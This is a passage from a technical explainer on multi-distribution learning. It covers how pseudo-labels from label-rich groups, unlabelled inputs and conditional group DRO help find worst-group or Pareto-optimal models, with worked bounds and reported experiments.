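Regret equals loss on a pseudo-labelled group, because the best-in-class loss is zero: the source's model belongs to F and fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly.

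Step 3 can use the game from multi-distribution learning, with regret in place of loss. Anyone who can run ERM on weighted examples can therefore run the whole algorithm.

Pseudo-labels contain only the source model's predictions, but those predictions are for the label-poor group's own inputs. The learner can therefore use them to estimate how much a compromise between the groups would increase that group's loss.

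### A regression with three groups

The earlier example with slopes of 0, 0.82 and 1 was a one-feature version of a problem that Awasthi and colleagues use to test this algorithm. In the original, each input x has many features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 in the label-rich groups 1 and 2, and σ in the label-poor group 3. The labels are u·x in group 1 and −u·x in group 2, where u is an unknown vector of length 1. Group 3 follows one of these two rules, but the learner doesn't know which. F contains all linear models, and the loss is squared error.

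Suppose group 3 follows group 1's rule. A model that predicts b(u·x) has a loss of (1 − b)² on group 1, (1 + b)² on group 2 and σ²(1 − b)² on group 3. For σ above 1, the worst-group loss is smallest when the last two are equal, which happens at b = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1). This gives

OPT = 4σ²/(σ + 1)²

At σ = 10, this gives the earlier figure of 3.3, compared with 100 for a learner that ignores group 3. As σ grows, OPT never exceeds 4, while the loss from ignoring group 3 grows as σ².

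Two other standard methods also do badly. If group 3 makes up 1% of the population, ERM on the pooled data chooses b = 0.50 and has a loss of about 25 on group 3, even with unlimited labels. Group DRO fails when it has only a few real labels from group 3. With 20 features and 5 labels, the labelled inputs typically reveal only a quarter of u, measured by squared length. A model that keeps this quarter and sets the rest to zero fits all 5 labels and has losses of 0.75 and 1.75 on groups 1 and 2. Its worst loss on the available data is therefore below OPT, but its true loss on group 3 is 75.

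With group 1 as the source, the pseudo-labels equal group 3's true labels, so step 3 solves the original problem exactly and reaches OPT. The learner needs only one label from group 3 to identify the source, because group 1's model predicts that label exactly and group 2's model predicts its negative. In a simulation with 20 features, Awasthi and colleagues got close to OPT with a single label from group 3. Using group 3's labels directly came close only as the number of labels approached 20.

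Few real problems have noiseless labels and two candidate rules that are exact opposites. A second, less favourable simulation had 100 features, five label-rich groups with about 1,000 labels each and ten label-poor groups with 5 labels each. The labels were noisy, and each label-poor group's rule was only close to its source's, with a transfer gap Δ of about 0.2. Given about 100 unlabelled inputs per label-poor group, the algorithm nearly reached the best possible worst-group loss of about 2, but neither ERM nor group DRO on the real labels did.

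When the team reduced the total number of labels, the algorithm still did well with 3 labels per label-poor group but not with fewer. They attribute the decline to the shortage of labels in those groups, but worse models from the label-rich groups could explain part of it. The label-rich groups also had fewer labels, about 200 each in the smallest run. With 100 features, a least-squares model fitted to 200 noisy examples has about nine times the excess risk of one fitted to 1,000.

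### A guarantee from the triangle inequality

The pseudo-labels will usually contain mistakes. To bound their effect in classification, let f_j be the source's best model for a label-poor group i, and let L̃_i(f) be the share of group i's inputs on which f disagrees with the pseudo-labels. By the definition of the transfer gap, f_j misclassifies at most a share L*_i + Δ of group i's inputs.

Whenever f is wrong about an example, either f_j is wrong too or the two models disagree. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So

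L_i(f) ≤ L̃_i(f) + L*_i + Δ and L̃_i(f) ≤ L_i(f) + L*_i + Δ

Write L* for the largest L*_i over all groups, and M(f) for the quantity that step 3 minimises, which is f's largest regret over the real and pseudo-labelled groups. Let f̂ be the model that the algorithm returns and f° the model that achieves OPT. Then:

- The worst-group loss of f̂ is at most M(f̂) + L* + Δ. For label-poor groups this is the first inequality. For label-rich groups, the loss is the regret plus L*_i.
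- M(f̂) is at most M(f°), because f̂ minimises M.
- M(f°) is at most OPT + L* + Δ. For label-poor groups this is the second inequality. For label-rich groups, regret can't exceed loss, which is at most OPT.

Together these give

worst-group loss of f̂ ≤ OPT + 2Δ + 2 max L*_i

With OPT = 0.10, Δ = 0.03 and max L*_i = 0.05, the bound is 0.26. The theorem therefore only guarantees a model that is wrong on at most 26% of its worst group, although one that is wrong on 10% exists. The same argument holds for any symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared error satisfies it only up to a factor of 2, so the bound becomes 4·OPT + 6Δ + 6 max L*_i, or 0.88 for the same figures.

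The bound is much more useful when each group is easy on its own but the groups conflict. If OPT is 0.30 because of such a conflict, and Δ and max L*_i are both 0.01, the bound is 0.34. In the regression with three groups, Δ and every L*_i are zero, so the algorithm can reach OPT exactly.

### How pseudo-labels erase noise

Awasthi and colleagues prove that both extra terms are necessary in general. The proof for Δ is the earlier example, where the label-poor group's correct slope could be on either side of the source's, so a loss of Δ is unavoidable.

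The example for L*_i is a classification problem with two label-rich groups and one label-poor group. Group 3 has two equally common inputs, a and b. In world A, the label of a is a coin toss and the label of b is always 0. In world B it is the other way round. F contains four models: f_1 and f_2, which are the best models for groups 1 and 2 respectively, and g and h.

| Model | Answers on a and b | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Loss on group 3, world A | Loss on group 3, world B |
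|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| f_2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| g | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| h | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The transfer gap is zero, because no model in F does better on group 3 than f_1 and f_2. But f_1 and f_2 are each always wrong on one of the other groups, so the learner has to choose between g and h. g achieves the OPT of 0.25 in world A, and h achieves it in world B. Without labels from group 3, the learner can't tell the worlds apart, and the wrong choice has a loss of 0.75, which is exactly OPT + 2 max L*_i. Choosing between g and h with equal probability for each prediction would give a loss of 0.50 in both worlds, still twice OPT.

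The pseudo-labels for a and b are both 0, whichever source the learner uses. Both g and h disagree with these labels on half the inputs, so the two look equally good. But answering 1 is harmless on the input whose label is a coin toss and always wrong on the other. The learner can't tell which input is which, because the pseudo-label is 0 whether the real label is 0 every time or half the time.

A few real labels don't necessarily solve the problem. Awasthi and colleagues extend the example to many inputs, half of which have coin-toss labels. F now contains a model for every way of answering 1 on exactly half of the inputs. However many labels group 3 has, there is a version with so many inputs that the labels give little information about most of them. The additional loss is then still at least half of max L*_i, which is 0.125 here.

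### Squared loss is more forgiving

Under squared loss, a wrong prediction increases a model's loss however noisy the labels are. The noise adds the same amount to every model's loss on a group, so removing it doesn't change which model is best for that group.

Awasthi and colleagues use this to remove most of the dependence on L*_i when F is convex, meaning that the average of any two models in F is also in F. Let R be the smallest worst-group regret of any model in F. For linear models with unrestricted coefficients, their proof shows that the algorithm's regret is at most 4R + 6Δ on every group. If R and Δ are both 0.01, the bound is 0.10, however noisy the labels are. Their general regret bound for squared loss adds 9 max L*_i, which would raise it to 0.55 if max L*_i were 0.05.

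The improvement is smaller if a label-poor group's best model lies on the edge of F. Suppose F contains only constant guesses between 0 and 1, but the group's mean label is −1. The best guess is 0, so a perfect source would supply pseudo-labels of 0. A guess of 1 has a regret of 1 on these pseudo-labels, but its true regret is 2² − 1² = 3. The two differ because the pseudo-labels don't reflect how far the mean lies outside F. In such cases the bound has another term, on the order of √(L*_i(R + Δ)).

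Wegel and colleagues show that pseudo-labels can also replace many real ones for a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

### Choosing the source with a few labels

A real developer rarely knows which group is the right source, and there may be no clear line between label-rich and label-poor groups. The second version of the algorithm makes both decisions from data. It requires a few labels from every group, and for each group i it does the following:

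1. Fit a model to the group's own labels.
2. Test every other group's model on those labels, and take the one with the lowest loss as the source.
3. Compare two scores. The score for real labels is the own model's training loss plus 3γ_i. The score for pseudo-labels is the source model's loss in the test plus ε + τ_i.
4. Use real labels if their score is lower, and pseudo-labels otherwise.

The learner then minimises the worst regret over all groups as before. In step 3, γ_i limits how far any model's loss on the group's labelled sample can be from its true loss, and is about √(d/n_i) for n_i labels. τ_i is the corresponding quantity for unlabelled inputs, and ε is the margin of error in testing the sources. The two sides need different margins because a model has an advantage on the examples it was trained on, and the other groups' models were not trained on this group's labels.

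Suppose d = 10 and a hospital has 1,000 labelled scans and 100,000 unlabelled ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, γ_i is 0.10 and τ_i is 0.01. If the hospital's own model has a training loss of 0.04, real labels score 0.34. If the best borrowed model has a loss of 0.12 and ε is 0.05, pseudo-labels score 0.18, so the algorithm uses them because their score is lower. With 100,000 labelled scans, γ_i would fall to 0.01. Even if the training loss rose to 0.07, real labels would then score 0.10 and the algorithm would use them instead.

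Choosing the source takes on the order of (log k)/ε² labels per group, however complex F is, because the learner only has to test k − 1 finished models. When k = 50, there are 2,450 pairings of a model with another group, and about 2,300 labels per group are enough to test them all to within 0.05, by the same standard bound that gave 740 labels for one model. Training a model from scratch with d = 1,000 would take on the order of 400,000 labels. The labelled examples have to be a random sample of the group. A platform that labels only the posts users have reported would be testing its sources on the wrong distribution.

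With finite samples, the guarantee depends on how well near-optimal models transfer. Let Δ_i be the largest regret that a near-optimal model for the source can have on group i, for the best choice of source. The worst-group loss is then at most

OPT + 2 max L*_i + C · max over i of min(γ_i, Δ_i + τ_i + ε)

for some constant C. Each group contributes the smaller of two errors, one from having few labels and the other from borrowing a model. A single group with few labels and no suitable source can therefore spoil the guarantee for everyone.

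Awasthi and colleagues prove that about (log k)/ε labels from the label-poor group can be necessary even when there is no noise and one source matches the group perfectly. With 64 label-rich groups, the 64 models might label six of the label-poor group's inputs in all 64 possible ways. Labelling one of these inputs then rules out only half the remaining models, and some of the six may be rare.

### When the source is wrong

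The guarantee holds for any choice of source, but it weakens as the source gets worse. Apart from sampling error, the worst-group loss is at most OPT plus twice the largest loss of any chosen source's model on the group it labels. A source whose model mislabels 40% of a group's examples adds 0.80 to the bound, which makes it useless.

In the regression with σ = 10, using group 2 as the source reverses the sign of every pseudo-label. The algorithm then returns b = −0.82, and its loss on group 3 is about 331, compared with 100 if it had ignored group 3. The loss is so large because group 3's large inputs dominate the compromise, which helps only if their labels are right.

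Serious mistakes in choosing a source are also the easiest to avoid. Suppose a group has five labels and two candidate sources, whose models make independent errors on 10% and 20% of the group's examples. If the learner breaks ties at random, it will choose the worse source about a third of the time, but that choice raises the error rate of the pseudo-labels by only 10 percentage points. If the second model is instead wrong on 60% of the examples, the learner will choose it only about 4% of the time. With hundreds of candidates, a bad one is more likely to do well by luck, so the number of labels has to grow with log k.

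### Guarding against every mixture of sources

If the label-poor group has no labels at all, the learner can't test the sources. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, propose a method that doesn't choose between them. Let L_0i(f) be the loss of f when the inputs come from the label-poor group and the labels follow group i's conditional distribution. Conditional group DRO solves

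min over f in F of max over i of L_0i(f)

This amounts to copying the label-poor group once for each source, labelling each copy with that source's conditional, and running group DRO on the copies. The solution therefore also guards against every mixture of the sources' conditionals. Ordinary group DRO mixes whole distributions, so it also guards against inputs that the label-poor group may never have. The two methods are equivalent if all the groups have the same input marginal.

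Conditional group DRO is meant to serve only the label-poor group, whereas Awasthi and colleagues want one model for everyone. In the regression with three groups, the two sources give opposite labels, so the cautious prediction under squared loss is zero, with a loss of 100 on group 3. A learner that picked one source's model for group 3 would have a loss of 0 if right and 400 if wrong. When the sources' labels completely disagree, the cautious prediction is the same as if group 3 were ignored, and a single label from group 3 would help far more than any number of unlabelled inputs.

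The method assumes that the label-poor group's conditional label distribution is a mixture of the sources' conditionals, with the same proportions for every input, though the groups needn't share a labelling rule. A hospital that follows one source's criteria for children and another's for adults breaks this assumption, even though each of its diagnoses agrees with one of the sources, and the problem can't be detected from unlabelled scans.

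The cautious answer also depends on how the learner measures loss. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) compares three criteria for regression. If any mixture is possible, the answer under each criterion is a weighted average of the source models.

- Squared error favours the noisier sources. If one source's mean label is 0 with a variance of 0.6, and another's is 1 with a variance of 0.1, the cautious guess is 0.25.
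- Regret ignores the noise and picks the centre of the smallest circle that encloses the source models, which is 0.5 in this case.
- Wang and colleagues' own criterion subtracts the loss of always predicting zero. It also ignores the noise, and it picks the mixture of models closest to zero. If the sources' slopes are 1 and 3, it uses 1, and if the slopes have opposite signs, it uses 0.

The third criterion keeps effects that the sources agree on and removes those they disagree on. If one source predicts 2x_1 + 3x_2 and the other 2x_1 − 3x_2, the result is 2x_1.

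Guo and colleagues minimise plain cross-entropy, which also gives more weight to noisier sources, as in the agnostic federated learning example. In their simulations, when two sources differed sharply in a few coefficients, the method tended to give more weight to the source with the smaller coefficients, whose labels are harder to predict.

### Estimating the cautious model

The learner must predict how each source would label another group's inputs. Guo and colleagues first fit a model of each source's label probabilities and apply it to the label-poor group's inputs. The predicted probabilities serve as soft pseudo-labels, so an input equally likely to have either label gets 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. These pseudo-labels preserve the source's noise, which may differ from the label-poor group's.

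The second step corrects the fitted model's errors. The learner measures how far the model's predictions are from the source's real labels, weighting each input by its density in the label-poor group divided by its density in the source. The source must therefore cover all the inputs that the label-poor group has. The learner also has to estimate this density ratio. With both steps, the remaining error depends on the product of the model's error and the ratio's error. If each is off by about 10%, the product is about 1%.

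For logistic regression with m features, Guo and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated coefficients, measured against those of the ideal cautious model, shrinks at a rate of √(m/n), where n is the number of labels in the smallest source. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. A simpler proof gives only the fourth root of m/n, which would require sixteen times as many. The faster rate requires n to be much larger than m³ and the unlabelled sample to be much larger than n. The sources must also differ enough, because the weights on identical sources are arbitrary. Even the ideal cautious model may be a poor one for the label-poor group if the sources conflict.

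In a simulation with two sources, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case loss over the possible mixtures than group DRO or ERM, whatever share of the data came from each source. The comparison favours conditional group DRO because it minimises this worst-case loss directly. Results from other simulations, with 200 to 2,000 labels per source, were consistent with the predicted rate.

The weights on the sources are much less stable. With two similar sources of 400 labels each, the weight on the first varied between 0 and 1 across runs, so a large weight is poor evidence that a source resembles the label-poor group. This instability also makes ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the model's coefficients too narrow. Guo and colleagues instead perturb the estimates hundreds of times, compute an interval for each resulting set of weights and take the union. This union kept 95% coverage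 in simulations where the ordinary intervals did not.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They report higher accuracy than earlier adaptation methods on image benchmarks, but for their main results they tuned the method on a few labelled examples from the target group.

A developer who knows something about the label-poor group can make the method less cautious by restricting the mixtures it considers. Suppose that, in the regression with three groups, an expert is confident that group 1's rule has a weight of at least 0.7 in the mixture for group 3. The slope along u then lies between 0.4 and 1. Wang and colleagues' criterion gives a slope of 0.4, which reduces the loss on group 3 from 100 to 36 if group 3 follows group 1's rule. Minimising the worst-case regret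 gives a slope of 0.7 and a loss of 9. If the expert is wrong and group 3 follows group 2's rule, the loss is 196 with a slope of 0.4 and 289 with a slope of 0.7.

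## Unlabelled data when the groups disagree

A model trained on one group can label another group's data usefully only if the two groups label their inputs in similar ways. Wegel and colleagues study what unlabelled data is worth without any such similarity. They assume instead that every group has some labels of its own and is easy to learn alone. Each group's best possible predictor f_i belongs to a small model class H with VC dimension d_H, so a modest number of labels is enough to find it. (For models that predict numbers, d_H stands for a standard extension of the VC dimension.)

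One model has to serve every group, and a good compromise between simple rules can be complicated. The learner therefore chooses the model from a larger class G with VC dimension d_G, which contains H and replaces F. Training a model from G directly needs a number of labels proportional to d_G. Wegel and colleagues show that, for some losses, the number of labels can depend on d_H alone, and only the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow with d_G.

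All this concerns models whose input doesn't identify the group. If the input includes the hospital's name, a model can give each hospital its own answer instead of a compromise.

### Pareto-optimal models

When groups disagree, usually no model is best for all of them. A model in G is Pareto optimal if every other model that does better on one group does worse on another. The table gives the excess risks of four models on two groups.

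| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Equal-weight average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A, B and C are Pareto optimal, but D isn't, because C does better on group 1 and equally well on group 2. The choice between A, B and C depends on how much each group matters, which no amount of data can determine.

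A scalarisation makes this choice by combining the k excess risks into one number to minimise. This number can be a weighted average or a weighted maximum, which multiplies each excess risk by its group's weight and takes the largest result. With equal weights, the weighted maximum selects C, the model with the smallest worst-group excess risk. No weighted average selects C, because A or B has an average of 0.5 or less whatever the weights. But if G is convex and the loss is squared error, every Pareto-optimal model minimises some weighted average.

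A developer may want to see the possible compromises before picking one. Wegel and colleagues therefore require the learner to return a near-optimal model for every scalarisation in a chosen family, such as all weighted averages.

### How common each input is

Suppose two groups have equal weight and the loss is squared error. Let p_1(x) and p_2(x) again be the densities of the two groups' inputs. Apart from a constant factor, a prediction of g at x adds

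p_1(x) (g − f_1(x))² + p_2(x) (g − f_2(x))²

to the average excess risk. If G is flexible enough to choose each prediction separately, the best choice is

g(x) = w(x) f_1(x) + (1 − w(x)) f_2(x)

where w(x) is group 1's density at x as a share of the two densities' sum.

For example, suppose x has density 1.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, and the groups' best predictions at x are 0.9 and 0.1. Group 1's share is then 0.8, so the best compromise is 0.74, which adds 0.20 to the sum of the two groups' losses. The midpoint of 0.5 would add 0.32. The compromise is closer to group 1's prediction because x is four times as common in group 1.

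The learner needs labels to find the predictions 0.9 and 0.1, but it can learn how common x is in each group from unlabelled inputs. Unlabelled data therefore helps the learner weigh each group, but it doesn't replace the group's labels. If group 2 had no labels, its best prediction at x could be 0.1 or 0.9. The best compromise would be 0.74 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

Here, unlabelled data is useful because the groups disagree. If f_1(x) and f_2(x) are equal, the formula gives the shared prediction whatever the densities are. In semi-supervised learning with a single group, by contrast, unlabelled inputs help only if their distribution is informative about the labels, for instance because inputs in the same cluster tend to have the same label.

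The formula also shows why G may have to be much larger than H, because the best compromise can vary with the densities even when each group's own rule is constant. In one example from Wegel and colleagues, f_1 and f_2 are constants, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the densities are 1 + 0.7 sin(20x) and 1 − 0.7 sin(20x). If the constants are 0.9 and 0.1, the best compromise is 0.5 + 0.28 sin(20x), a wave with about three peaks. Its average excess risk is about 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the best constant.

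With unequal weights, w(x) is group 1's share of the total density at x after each density is multiplied by its group's weight. The compromise that minimises the largest excess risk across groups has the same form, but the learner has to find the weights.

### Two coins with the same best guess

With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, knowing the groups' best classifiers and densities is not enough. Suppose there is only one possible input, so each group's labels are flips of a biased coin. The table compares two cases.

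| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 in group 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of label 1 in group 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Best answer for group 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best answer for group 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error of answering 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Average error of answering 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Each group's best answer is the same in both cases, but the best compromise is 1 in case 1 and 0 in case 2. In general, 1 is the better compromise if the two probabilities add up to more than 1. Each group's best classifier shows only whether that group's probability is above or below one half.

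Wegel and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of labels. They take d_G inputs that models in G can label in every possible way, and draw both groups' inputs uniformly from them. At each input, one group's label is biased and the other's is a fair coin flip. When biased, group 1's label is 1 with probability 1/2 + 4ε, and group 2's is 1 with probability 1/2 − 4ε. Wherever the biases are, always answering 1 is therefore optimal for group 1 and always answering 0 for group 2. H needs only these two models. The best compromise answers 1 where group 1's label is biased and 0 where group 2's is.

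To get within ε of the best average, a model has to match this compromise on at least three quarters of the inputs. For ε = 0.01, the learner has to tell a probability of 54% from one of 50% at most inputs, which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels each, or d_G/ε² in total. With k groups, the learner faces about k/2 separate problems of this kind. A learner that must do well for every weighted average therefore needs on the order of

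kd_G/ε²

labels, even if it knows every group's best classifier and marginal exactly.

The groups in this example don't conflict, since the best compromise has no excess risk on either. The worst excess risk is never smaller than the average, so the example also shows that, for two groups, minimising the worst excess risk takes on the order of d_G/ε² labels.

### Bregman losses

Squared error avoids this problem because its best prediction is the mean label. The best predictions for the two coins are 0.9 and 0.4 in case 1, and 0.6 and 0.1 in case 2, so a learner that knows these predictions can tell the cases apart. The best compromise is 0.65 in case 1 and 0.35 in case 2.

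The same is true of every Bregman loss. Such a loss starts from a strictly convex function φ. The loss for predicting ŷ when the label is y is the height of φ at y above the tangent to φ at ŷ:

ℓ(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ)(y − ŷ)

Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error. For labels of 0 and 1, choosing φ(y) = y log y + (1 − y) log(1 − y) gives cross-entropy. For any Bregman loss, the best prediction at x is the mean label f_i(x), and the excess risk of a model g on group i is the average of

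ℓ(f_i(x), g(x))

over the group's inputs. No labels appear in this expression. Once the learner knows f_i, it can estimate the excess risk of every model in G from unlabelled inputs alone. The density-weighted formula also holds for cross-entropy and all other Bregman losses, provided every group uses the same one.

Wegel and colleagues note that, apart from transformations of the labels, only Bregman losses split up in this way. Absolute error doesn't, for example, because its best prediction is the median, and knowing the median isn't enough to work out how much worse another prediction would be.

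A Bregman loss makes the compromise between groups easier to find but doesn't guarantee that it is fair. For example, a prediction of 0.74 is too low for a group whose true probability is 0.9 and far too high for one whose true probability is 0.1. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) show in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* that even the best possible predictor for the worst-case objective can be much better calibrated for some groups than for others.

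### The pseudo-labelling algorithm

The algorithm of Wegel and colleagues follows directly from the formula for excess risk:

1. Fit a model h_i from H to each group's labelled examples.
2. Use h_i to predict the labels of group i's own unlabelled inputs, and keep the predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. For each scalarisation, find the model in G that minimises it, using the average of ℓ(h_i(x), g(x)) over group i's unlabelled inputs as the estimate of g's excess risk on that group.

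The learner never has to estimate a density explicitly. In the example with densities of 1.6 and 0.4, if both groups supply equally many unlabelled inputs, about eight in ten inputs near x come from group 1. Those eight have pseudo-labels of 0.9, and the other two have 0.1. A flexible model trained on all ten under squared error predicts the mean pseudo-label, 0.74.

With zero-one loss, the algorithm can be inconsistent, which means it can settle on a wrong answer however much data it has. Suppose group 1 has a weight of 1/4 and its label is always 1, while group 2 has a weight of 3/4 and its label is 1 with probability 0.4. The average loss is 0.45 for answering 1 and 0.55 for answering 0, so 1 is the better answer. But the pseudo-labels are 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, so the algorithm follows the group with the larger weight and answers 0. Ordinary training on the real labels would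 find the right answer.

The remedy is to learn label probabilities instead of just the more likely label. If the probability of label 1 at x is θ, giving the less likely answer raises the error rate by |2θ − 1|. In the counterexample, answering 0 adds an excess risk of 1 on group 1, or 0.25 after weighting. Answering 1 adds only 0.2 on group 2, or 0.15 after weighting, so the corrected algorithm answers 1. The number of labels needed then depends on the complexity of the class of probability functions, which may be much simpler or much more complex than G. In the example behind the lower bound, the dimension of this class must be at least d_G, so learning probabilities saves no labels there.

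### How many labels the algorithm saves

Wegel and colleagues prove that about kd_H/ε⁴ labelled and kd_G/ε² unlabelled examples are enough for Bregman losses that are bounded and don't change too abruptly. This bound covers weighted averages, weighted maxima and many other scalarisations at once. For weighted averages alone, stronger conditions reduce the number of labels needed to about kd_H/ε. The table compares label counts for k = 50, d_H = 10 and d_G = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

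| Method | Bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels only | kd_G/ε² | 50 million | 5 billion |
| Pseudo-labelling, general bound | kd_H/ε⁴ | 5 million | 50 billion |
| Pseudo-labelling, weighted averages | kd_H/ε | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| On-demand sampling, worst group only | (d_G + k)/ε² | 1 million | 100 million |

For the general bound to be lower than the bound for training on labels, ε² must be greater than d_H/d_G, which here means an ε above about 0.03. At ε = 0.01 the general bound is ten times the other, but the algorithm itself doesn't necessarily do worse, since both figures are upper bounds. A developer who only wants a low worst-group loss and can choose where to collect labels has a better guarantee from on-demand sampling in both columns.

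The fourth power of ε arises because errors in h_i affect the estimates for other models. Suppose f_1 predicts 0.9 at some input, h_1 predicts 0.92 and the compromise g predicts 0.5. The excess risk of h_1 is only 0.0004, but the estimated excess risk of g is 0.42² = 0.176 instead of 0.4² = 0.160, an error of 0.016. In general, this error is proportional to the square root of h_1's excess risk, so estimating to within ε requires h_1 to have an excess risk of about ε². The general bound assumes that this excess risk falls only as √(d_H/n), where n is the number of labels in the group, so reaching ε² takes d_H/ε⁴ labels.

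For squared error and a convex H, the excess risk of h_1 falls faster, roughly as d_H/n. By the same argument, each group needs only about d_H/ε² labels, even for the worst-group objective. In the table's example, that is 50,000 labels in total at ε = 0.1 and 5 million at ε = 0.01, both fewer than on-demand sampling needs.

Weighted averages allow the still faster rate because they are flat near their minimum. Suppose two groups have equal densities and best predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. The best compromise is 0.5 for both the average and the maximum. If h_1 predicts 0.92 instead of 0.9, minimising the average gives a compromise of 0.51. This raises the average excess risk by 0.0001, the square of the error in the compromise. But it raises the worst excess risk, which is now on group 2, by 0.0081, from 0.1600 to 0.1681.

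The maximum is lowest at 0.5, where the two groups' excess risks cross, and it rises in proportion to the distance from 0.5 in either direction. To get within ε of the best worst-group value, the learner has to find the compromise to within about ε, and estimating a mean that precisely takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy labels. The rate kd_H/ε therefore can't hold for the worst-group objective in general, even with squared error and a single possible input.

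The fast rate also requires G to be convex and the weighted average to curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. H must contain every model that lies between f_i and any other model in H. Wegel and colleagues leave open how far the result extends beyond weighted averages.

### Tests with a few dozen labels

Wegel and colleagues tested the algorithm on small artificial problems. For regression, they used the two groups with wave-shaped densities and limited the models in H to a slope of at most 0.2. With 4,096 unlabelled inputs per group, pseudo-labelling needed few labels to come close to the best compromise. Training on labels alone needed roughly 4,000 per group to do as well. With labels fixed at 32 per group, pseudo-labelling kept improving as they added unlabelled inputs to both groups. Adding them to only one group soon stopped helping, because the learner still had too few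 inputs from the other.

These results match their theory for this problem, which bounds the error by a multiple of

(L_H/n)^(2/3) + (L_G/N)^(2/3)

where L_H and L_G are the steepest slopes allowed in H and G, and n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples per group. The wave 0.5 + 0.28 sin(20x) has a maximum slope of 5.6, which is 28 times the limit for H. If G allows slopes up to 5.6, the two terms are equal when each group has 28 unlabelled inputs for every labelled one.

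For classification under cross-entropy, they used two groups whose inputs lie mostly on opposite sides of a central region. In each group, label 1 becomes more likely towards that group's own side. A linear model describes either group perfectly, but the best compromise between them isn't linear. By the density-weighted formula, its probability of label 1 is about 0.80 two units to either side of the centre and 0.62 at the centre. A cubic model can represent this shape, but it fitted badly when they trained it on only 24 labels per group. Pseudo-labelling with a linear model for each group, 400 unlabelled inputs per group and a cubic compromise reduced this error.

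In a harder version, some inputs occurred in both groups with opposing labels, so no model could do well on both. With 25 labelled and 300 unlabelled examples per group, pseudo-labelling gave better compromises than training on the labels alone, whether with linear or more flexible models. The team then switched to zero-one loss and raised the number of labels to 400 per group. The algorithm still found Pareto-optimal models, but often not the one that matched the given weighting. This might not affect a developer who plotted all the compromises and picked one by eye, but one who fixed the weights in advance would get a different balance from the one requested.

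An earlier paper, *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025), used a similar two-stage method for problems with many features. In linear regression, the best compromise depends on how the features vary together in each group, which the learner can estimate without labels. If each group's own rule uses only a few features, the learner may need only a small number of labels to find it, even though the compromise may use many more features. Wegel and colleagues credit the paper with proving that unlabelled data is necessary in high-dimensional linear regression.

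### Small specialists and a large generalist

The most direct follow-up so far, *Multi-Objective Learning for Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to diffusion models that generate images or robot movements. These models learn to turn random noise into an output that fits a given condition, such as a text prompt or a camera view. The condition serves as the input and the output as the label, so a prompt without a picture counts as unlabelled. A small specialist model for each group generates outputs for that group's unlabelled conditions. A large generalist model then trains on the real and generated pairs together.

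For the squared error that diffusion models minimise in training, Cheng and colleagues prove that about kC_H/ε² labelled pairs are enough, where C_H measures the complexity of the specialists and grows with their number of parameters. The bound also holds for the worst-group objective. It improves on 1/ε⁴ because the specialists' error falls in proportion to 1/n.

The guarantee is weaker for the generated outputs themselves. Getting their distribution within total variation distance ε of the best achievable takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ labelled pairs in general, and 1/ε² for weighted averages if the generalist's class is convex. Both results assume that each specialist class contains the true model for its group. If it doesn't, the generalist learns the specialists' errors, and more data won't remove them.

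The team tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to stack cubes or pick one up. The specialists had about 85 million parameters and the generalist 293 million. The scene had four versions, with different materials for the table, floor and wall. For each version, a specialist learned from about 900 demonstrations of stacking or 100 of picking up, then attempted the task from 5,000 new starting positions. The generalist trained on the demonstrations and up to 800 successful attempts per version. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the generalist and of the same network trained only on the demonstrations.

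| Test scene | Stacking, demonstrations only | Stacking, with specialists | Picking up, demonstrations only | Picking up, with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 43 | 25 | 69 |
| Varied materials | 36 | 44 | 26 | 49 |
| Varied materials and lighting | 24 | 40 | 35 | 41 |
| Varied materials, lighting and camera | 8 | 22 | 26 | 42 |

Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the three gains of 6 to 8 points could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. Some of the improvement may come from the simulator, which checked every attempt and let the team discard the failures. Those checks provide information about the right output that purely unlabelled data would not, and the theory doesn't include such a check.

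A second experiment had no such filter. The task was to fill in the hidden parts of face photographs, and the groups were three kinds of mask. The specialists learned from 10,000 complete photographs and filled in another 18,000 for the generalist to train on. The generalist's signal-to-noise ratio was 0.6 to 1.4 decibels higher than that of the same network trained on only the 10,000 photographs, so its squared error was roughly 13% to 28% lower.

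Both experiments support the idea that small specialists can provide useful training data for a large model. They are a weaker test of how well the method balances groups that disagree. The generalist can usually tell which group an input belongs to, because a mask is visible in the photograph and the materials are visible in the robot's scene, so it rarely has to compromise.

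## Experiments with neural networks on unlabelled data and weak groups

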